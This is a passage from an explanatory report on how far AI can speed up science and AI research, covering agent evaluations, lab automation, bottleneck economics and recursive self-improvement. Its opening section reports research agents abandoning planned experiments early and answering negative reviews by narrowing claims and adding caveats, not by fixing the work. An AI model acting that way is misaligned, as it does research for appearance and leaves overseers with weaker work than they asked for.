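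| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 researchers the team had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, and one minor finding about personas interested the reviewers.

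The agents failed at deciding what would count as a good test. They tried promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had given a mildly positive result. In the other project, a few detection signals failed and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. The human author Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

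AI reviewers found many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents' own blind review never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their running budget unspent. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

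Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Until someone does, these results remain better evidence about open-ended research than the AI laboratories' own ratings of how much research their models do.

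### Repeating published research

Replication tests are easier to score because someone already knows the answer, but they vary widely in difficulty. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the original code and data and has to reproduce the results. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, or about 95% after the benchmark's developers corrected grading errors.

In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent receives only a machine-learning paper and must write the code from scratch. When the benchmark launched in April 2025, the best agent scored 21% across 20 papers. On three of those papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41% after 48 hours. Stanford's AI Index 2026 reported that frontier agents scored below 20% on paper-scale replication.

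Those low scores are from 2025 models. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study built and ran everything they needed for new projects, so later models would probably do much better at the coding part of replication. But replication also requires working out details a paper leaves unclear, and good engineering may not be enough for that.

### Laboratory science

The largest closed-loop experiment with a language model was in biochemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures over six rounds. The companies reported a cost per gram of protein 40% lower than that of the best earlier method.

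The model chose the 36,000 mixtures thousands at a time and learned from the results only between rounds, so they were not 36,000 separate research ideas. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. People set the goal, loaded the chemicals and improved the procedure. The companies tested one protein in one production system, so other proteins might not show the same saving.

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, mainly generates hypotheses. Several agents based on Gemini propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top answer, that the DNA attaches to the tails of different viruses, matched a finding the team had confirmed by experiment but not published. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told New Scientist that all the information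 had already been published, but in separate pieces, which the system combined correctly.

Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse presented the same year, covered more stages of research. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and suggested drugs to test. People did the laboratory work, while Robin analysed the data, proposed the next round and eventually picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. The drug worked in cells in a dish, but much more testing would be needed to show that it helps patients.

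A-Lab shows that an automated laboratory can carry out an experiment and still misinterpret the result. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the results and found no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. In the predicted structures, two metals occupied separate, regular positions, but in the samples the metals were probably mixed at random across those positions, which produces a very similar X-ray pattern.

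Ceder answered that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, and that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robotic synthesis, since the robots did make many of the powders unaided. It doesn't support the claim of new materials, because that claim depended on the analysis.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A Copenhagen group said in the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because "helped" could mean anything from supplying a decisive idea to summarizing someone else's data. A dated record of what Claude was told and what it then proposed would show how much it contributed.

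AI can also advise people who do the manual work. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices did laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 language models, and the main outcome didn't differ significantly between the groups. This result is weak evidence about experienced scientists or the models of late 2026.

### Reliability by research stage

| Research stage | What AI does reliably | What still needs people | Missing evidence |
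| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Little that anyone has shown | Most projects started from a human goal | Who posed OpenAI's mathematical problems, and how AI's choices compare with scientists' |
| Forming a hypothesis | Plausible ideas, sometimes the same as experts' | Judging whether an idea is new | How many of its ideas fail when tested |
| Designing an experiment | Searching set options for a measurable goal | Deciding what would settle an open question | Shadow evaluations with the newest models |
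| Running it | Most computer experiments, and standard steps in automated laboratories | Loading, repairs and delicate manual work | Trials in ordinary laboratories |
| Analysing the result | Calculations with a clear measure of success | Seeing when the data don't support the conclusion | Error rates across several sciences |
| Checking and reporting | Formal proofs, if the statement is right | Matching code to paper, giving credit and explaining the result | How many unformalised proofs survive expert review |

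The same system can be excellent at one stage of research and poor at another, like the agents that ran hundreds of experiments on badly chosen data. AI also looks more reliable than it is when developers publish its successes and leave out its failures. OpenAI usefully disclosed that its model attempted about 4,000 problems, but without a list of those problems, readers can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model does poorly.

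## How automating tasks translates into faster science

An AI system that does only some stages of research well will speed up a project by less than its best results suggest, because the project still has to wait for the other stages. Suppose a study of memory in mice takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent on reading, planning, programming and analysis, and 20 on training the animals. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, that part takes 8 weeks. Training the mice still takes 20, so the whole study takes 28 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

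In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest goes at its old pace,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the mouse study, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10. Even if AI did its part instantly, the study would still take 20 weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it has to run step by step.

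Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold. By this formula, a tenfold speedup requires that at most 10% of the work continue at its old pace, even if AI does the rest instantly.

### How far one input can replace another

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of jobs, but laboratories can change how they work when something becomes cheaper, for instance by running more simulations and fewer experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily they can make such changes. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and laboratories respond by using about 5% more computing per researcher, σ is 0.5.

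For two equally important inputs, *x* and *y*, the standard formula for output is

Y = (½*x*^*r* + ½*y*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

When both inputs are 1, output is also 1. If *x* then grows 100-fold and σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of *xy*, and output rises to 10.

| Elasticity, σ | Output when one input rises 100-fold | Output when it rises without limit |
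| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (either input will do) | 50.5 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, with each part of the work weighted by the time it takes.

### How much research could speed up

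Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies this kind of formula to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks how much progress a fixed research budget produces as AI improves. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. For this last factor he mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5, roughly the median that an earlier study he co-wrote had estimated across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared the people in research teams, so its estimate may not apply to machines.

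About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If AI became infinitely good at everything this third pays for, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on the tasks people still do, buying 1.5 times as much of their work. Together, these effects would make research 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5). But AI can't replace a microscope or a building. If it could do only half of what the machines and materials do now, Jones's figure would fall to 1.44.

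The gains are larger when AI takes over tasks that people do. The table's last column uses Jones's formula for infinitely capable AI, and the middle column leaves out the benefit of reallocating money.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up if spending on the remaining tasks stays the same | Largest speed-up if all the money moves to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
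| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

In this model, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible. Beyond that point, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI automates 60% of human tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to make research ten times as fast, but if it automates 80%, about ten times as productive is enough.

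The figure of 225 assumes that a laboratory can spend 15 times as much on its last few human tasks and get 15 times as much done. That may work for labelling images, because the laboratory can hire more people, but it won't work for waiting for mice to grow old. In fields that depend on that kind of waiting, the middle column is the better guide. Jones also calculates only the initial jump, and expects the longer-run effect on growth rates to be smaller because discoveries become harder to make. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

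### What weak links do to growth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, studies the same problem across the whole economy. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. His slides on the same work use radiologists as an example. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. One reason is that their work involves much more than reading scans.

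*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3, which implies a stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones assumes. One piece of evidence is that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall, because the price of computing drops faster than its use grows.

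Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly all its cognitive labour, with infinite productivity. At an elasticity of 0.3, they calculate that GDP would rise by only 18% (their formula gives 19%). At 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can't measure directly for AI. The 50% gain is smaller than the 2.25-fold gain Benjamin Jones finds for the same share and elasticity, because Jones and Tonetti assume here that no resources move to the remaining tasks.

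Their full model includes research, which automation speeds up and which in turn makes more automation possible. They run it with two sets of assumptions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential task.

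The gap between the two cases shows how much depends on the pace of automation, although the infinite income shouldn't be taken literally. Jones and Tonetti had to estimate the historical pace by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated and when, a method they call "heroic measurement". They find that machines in the business sector improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but halving the estimated pace of automation cuts that minimum to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary, and an earlier version put the gain in 2060 at 19% instead of 13%.

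AI developers tend to expect much faster change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the difference to economists' belief in weak links. But people who accept the weak-links framework can still disagree about how fast change will come. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

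These growth forecasts are also an imperfect guide to the speed of science, because science could speed up a good deal before the economy does. A proof of a famous conjecture may add nothing to GDP, and useful discoveries still face what EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* calls "barriers to implementation".

### Five limits on intelligence

The economists' models show how much a bottleneck matters but not where to find one. Amodei gives a list in "Machines of Loving Grace", where he asks how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

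- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at their own pace, so an experiment on them takes a minimum time however clever its designer is.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little evidence to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. When three stars of similar mass orbit one another, small errors in a forecast of their paths grow exponentially. If the errors double every year, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten years.
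- People impose constraints. The law requires clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so a scientist who sends a command to a probe near Neptune waits more than eight hours for the answer.

The obstacles that Musslick and colleagues describe limit which tasks a machine can do. Amodei's limits would remain even if machines could do every task, because a robot biologist would still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

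### Ways round a bottleneck

Amodei expects these limits to restrict AI severely at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI would shorten the slow part of the work as well as speeding up the rest. If a new method cut the animals' training in the mouse study from 20 weeks to 5, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to twentyfold.

Simulation can shorten the slow part. A chemist can test a million molecules on a computer and make only the ten most promising. Simulation works much less well for living animals. Researchers can also replace a slow measurement with a quick one. A blood test that predicted dementia years ahead would greatly shorten trials of preventive drugs. But someone would first have to follow patients for years to show that the test predicts dementia, so the first such test can take as long to validate as the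 slow measurement it replaces.

Another way to speed up research is to run experiments in parallel. If each of ten drugs needs a two-year study in ageing mice, a laboratory with enough mice can finish all ten in two years instead of 20. This is harder when each study depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a line of research needs five two-year studies in a row, and each has two possible outcomes that lead to different next studies. A rich laboratory could start every possible study at once, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 studies, and finish in two years instead of ten. With ten possible outcomes at each step, it would need 11,111 studies. It would also have to know in advance what to do after each result, which is rarely possible in new research.

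Better instruments have probably done the most to speed up science in the past. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so biologists now routinely do studies that nobody could afford before. But Benjamin Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes also far surpass the human eye without having sped up science in proportion.

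AI could differ from earlier tools, which each improved a few tasks and left people to do the rest. A computer, for example, couldn't decide what to calculate next. If AI can take over most of the surrounding tasks too, the history of single tools is a poor guide to its effects. Benjamin Jones's own figures are consistent with this, since they rise steeply once AI does most of what people do. The disagreement is then about how many tasks remain and whether money can speed them up.

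### Checking as a bottleneck

Testing ideas is likely to be among the hardest of these tasks to automate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that when AI makes hypotheses very easy to produce, the laboratories, materials and volunteers needed to test them become the scarce resources. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in automated science, so its emphasis on the obstacles is notable.

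In materials science, programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but a laboratory working at the pace of Berkeley's A-Lab, which attempted 58 materials in 17 days, would need about 800 years to attempt a million. Chemists could build more laboratories, and they wouldn't want to make every predicted crystal, but they would need a reliable way to choose which ones to make.

Computer-aided design has made it easier to come up with new drugs, but it hasn't yet made them cheaper to develop. After inflation, the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Clinical trials are a major reason, because they need volunteers, and testing a treatment for a chronic disease means watching patients for years.

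Tomašev and colleagues point out that better AI could even make recruitment harder, by finding treatments that suit only small groups of patients. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 people and doctors can recruit 1,000 a year. If the treatment suits one patient in ten, recruitment takes ten years. But a treatment aimed at the right patients often has a larger effect, and detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many people. Recruitment would then take about two and a half years, compared with one year if the treatment suited every patient.

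Other fields have similar waits. A crop bred to resist drought has to grow through one or more seasons in different climates. A new battery may explode, so engineers can't let a program try designs freely. Old records and simulations can help researchers discard weak ideas, but they can't replace these tests.

The bottleneck is much smaller where a computer can do the checking, as Lean does in mathematics. Software is similar. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that AI can write and test a program thousands of times without touching the physical world, which it can't do with a drug or a chip.

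Tomašev and colleagues propose allocating scarce testing capacity through markets in which AI agents and scientists bid for data and laboratory time. Ideally, the price of data would reflect how much uncertainty it removes, much like expected information gain. Companies could also sell the results of failed experiments. Better allocation would help, particularly if it stopped laboratories from testing ideas that others had already ruled out. But this is only a proposal, and markets can't speed up experiments that have to wait for a growing season. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that prices can't capture everything that makes research worth doing.

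### More papers on fewer topics

Even if AI makes each scientist more productive, science as a whole may gain less. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans found signs of this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural science papers for research that had used AI tools. Compared with experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that penalises both papers missed and papers wrongly included.

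In one study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. The team measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. AI research covered 4.63% less of this space than other research, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The team thinks AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

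The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so it can't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may have adopted AI first. The fall in the range of topics is fairly small. Most of the papers predate today's research agents, so the results mainly describe tools that analyse data rather than systems that choose experiments.

Still, the pattern makes sense, because a researcher who needs a job has good reason to pick a topic where AI quickly produces a publishable result, even if the field would benefit more from work on a different topic. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* explains that peer review and competition for funding have only ever partly aligned such career interests with the growth of knowledge.

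In a reply on Programmable Mutter, someone from Google DeepMind cites a study in which AlphaFold widened research by helping researchers find the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. The study's design was better suited to showing cause and effect, but DeepMind partly funded it. AlphaFold may also be unusual because it supplies predictions for almost every known protein, including those few researchers study. Tools that need a lot of data on each new topic would be more likely to narrow research.

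### The argument that AI could slow science

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. If producing papers isn't what holds science back, a tool for producing more of them won't help much. They compare using such a tool to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

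They also give reasons to expect harm. Scientists can easily misuse machine learning. In 2023 the two researchers reported that leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into a model's training data, had affected 294 papers across 17 fields and often made results look far too good. AI might also keep scientists using bad theories longer. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth could improve their predictions by adding more circles to their model. A powerful prediction program would have made that easier and given them less reason to look for a better theory.

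One reply is that the growth in papers may have prevented a worse slowdown. If discoveries are getting harder, as Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, steady progress requires more and more research, and AI could supply it. Another is that AI can find mistakes as well as make them. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* argues that mass-produced science needn't be poor, any more than mass-produced clothes are. It predicts that the public will benefit, but also that telling good analysis from bad will be a major challenge.

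How well researchers can identify important papers largely determines whether AI slows science or merely speeds it up less than people hope. Suppose the researchers in a field can carefully read 1,000 papers a year, and that before AI they wrote 1,000 a year, of which 100 were important. With AI they write 3,000, of which 150 are important. If they can't tell in advance which papers deserve attention, they will read a third of them and find about 50 important ones, half as many as before. If AI can reliably sort the papers, they could find all 150.

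## Whether AI can speed up the sciences it depends on

If human-level AI has to wait for a result from another science, the length of the wait depends on which steps in that science are slow, and on whether AI can shorten them. AI research, chip-making and the study of minds and brains differ greatly in how long one test takes:

| Field | Test | Rough time to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Train a small network with a new learning rule | Hours or days |
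| AI research | Try the rule in a model of the largest size | Weeks or months |
| Chip-making | Send silicon wafers through a changed process | About three months |
| Cognitive science | Run a short experiment online | Days |
| Neuroscience | See whether mice keep a memory for half a year | More than half a year |

Better AI can shorten the time between tests in every field, but it can shorten the tests themselves mainly where they run on a computer. If the missing result needs ten half-year mouse experiments in a row, it will take at least five years, however capable the AI is.

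### What the AI laboratories measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude does. The index uses the Epoch AI scale described earlier, on which a person still supervises when AI "leads" a task. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or did large chunks under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

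Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, as Mint reports, and had its own models do the rating. These models may misjudge how much a model contributed, and the records may leave out decisions that people made in conversation. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February risk report, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. METR criticized the report's staff survey for, among other things, its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

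Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, the speed-up formula gives a factor of only 1.35. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. Anthropic finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people then couldn't review the code fast enough.

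OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

OpenAI's 18 November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the models may have improved less than these rates did.

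OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The effect on a whole team's output is probably smaller, because a team that lost 40% of its people would have more compute for each person who remained. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they come from people who use the agents every day.

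The improvement in finished models looks smaller still. Between May and October, the time agents spent working for each researcher rose about elevenfold, but OpenAI's models have gained only 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's own figure for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives both rates. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, though some of the difference may come from the different methods and periods. Work that agents did in October may also take months to affect a released model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that the increase in activity doesn't by itself establish faster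 scientific progress.

People still supply most of the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers who did the basic training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every central idea.

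Models may be getting better at research judgment too. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues evaluated were worst at deciding what would count as a good test.

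### Whether better AI keeps speeding up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating if developers stopped adding people and chips. Better AI would have to improve research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Their condition is

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

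- *r* is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists take *r* to be 1.
- *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index.
- *k* is the number of points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Past models suggest 6.5.

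So *u* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. To estimate *u*, the economists start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

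Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, the better AI raises research effort by about half, but since *r* is 1, effort has to double to keep progress going at the same rate. AI research would slow down without more people or chips, but developers have kept adding both.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The engineers probably overstated their gain, which would make *u* smaller. But 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those eight added about 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

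Agents also help more with some kinds of AI research than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect them to do well on changes that are cheap to test, such as those to a model's prompt or harness. Changes to the basic training are harder because testing them at full scale is slow and expensive. Some of the easy improvements are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

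Cunningham and colleagues think agents might quickly improve the abilities that benchmarks measure without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. A laboratory trying to build an AI that learns continuously would need such a breakthrough. They add that a narrow system could still come across one while pursuing a higher score.

### Chips and data centres

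Google has published some of the clearest figures on AI's contribution to computing hardware. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues presented a program, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to place large components on a chip. It produces a layout in under six hours, while engineers could take months. In 2024 Google DeepMind said AlphaChip had laid out 25 blocks of Google's latest AI chip with 6.2% less wiring than engineers' layouts.

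Other researchers dispute how good Google's chip layout method is. Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested it in 2023 and didn't find a clear advantage over existing methods. Google replied that Kahng's team hadn't trained the program on earlier chips first and had given it too little compute. Google's use of the layouts shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but other programs might have produced layouts that were just as good.

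AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write and revise programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%, so that calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. In 2016, DeepMind cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%, though cooling is a fairly small part of a data centre's total energy use.

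These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but are small compared with the effect of making more chips. The total capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a 0.7% gain equals about two days of growth.

AI could speed up chip design further, because engineers can simulate and check a circuit before making it. Manufacturing is slower to change. A wafer takes about three months to go through the hundreds of steps in a modern factory, so five rounds of changes that each depend on the last take more than a year. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. New methods can take decades to reach mass production. Researchers first printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet light in the 1980s, and chipmakers began mass production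 with it around 2019.

Data centres need electricity, land and permission as well as chips. AI can help to plan a site, but it can't make local residents agree to it. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI research could partly make up for slow chip-making. Suppose human-level AI needs a thousand times more compute than developers can now use. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, existing hardware could be enough in about 6.3 years. If AI made that progress 1.5 times as fast, the wait would fall to about 4.2 years. These estimates hold only if the new algorithms help at the amount of compute available today. The largest known gain, from the transformer, grew with the amount of compute, so better algorithms may not fully replace more chips.

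### Predicting the results of brain research

In neuroscience, AI can already help choose which experiments are worth doing. The BrainGPT test mentioned earlier was part of a 2024 study by Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues. They took 200 summaries of recent papers from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. A language model picked the version to which it gave the higher probability as text.

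General-purpose models averaged 81% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. BrainGPT, which was trained further on two decades of papers, scored about 3 percentage points higher than the model it was built from. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were also using the description of the experiment.

A laboratory could use such a model to decide which experiment to run first. If a well-calibrated model gives one of two possible results a 95% probability, the experiment can provide at most about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit if the model gives both results equal probability. The laboratory would therefore learn more, on average, by starting with experiments whose results the model predicts with little confidence, provided that those results distinguish between the theories of interest.

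But a model trained on published papers is probably best at predicting results that resemble earlier ones. If human-level AI depends on a discovery that overturns what neuroscientists believe, the model may confidently predict the wrong result, and a laboratory that trusted it would put off the decisive experiment.

### Programs that discover models of behaviour

AI systems can also look for theories in existing data. Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues did this in 2021 with human answers to nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. They trained neural networks to predict the answers, each restricted to the form of a particular theory, such as that people weigh each gamble separately. By comparing the networks, they could see which assumptions made the predictions less accurate. In the best theory they found, how people value outcomes and probabilities depends on the gambles on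 offer.

In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro, Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write theories as short computer programs. Their system tested each program on records of people, rats and fruit flies that were learning which choices brought rewards. It kept the programs that predicted behaviour best and prompted the language model to improve them. For each species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written. Researchers can read the programs to check what each step is supposed to do.

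Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar obtained similar gains with neural networks of only one to four units. A network that small has so few internal states that researchers can plot how each choice and reward changes it. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted individual people and animals better than standard models.

This work helps scientists form theories much faster, but the tasks are far simpler than learning a nurse's job, and AI researchers already have good methods for learning from rewards. A model of how people keep skills for years would be more useful to them, but the data would take years to collect.

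Automation can improve an experiment's data even when it can't make the experiment faster. Musslick and colleagues describe how automated recording helped to remove experimenters' expectations from studies of newborn chicks. The automated studies failed to support earlier evidence that the chicks could learn statistical patterns. The chicks still took as long to grow, but other researchers could avoid building on a doubtful finding.

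### A proof that finding the right theory is intractable

Some of the difficulty in cognitive science may come from mathematics rather than slow experiments. In *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij study an idealised scientist who sees a set of behaviours and has to infer a theory that could have produced them. They prove that this problem is intractable in some versions and that no computer program can solve it in others. Van Rooij also worked on the Dr Ingenia proof, which concerned building a human-like mind rather than explaining one that already exists.

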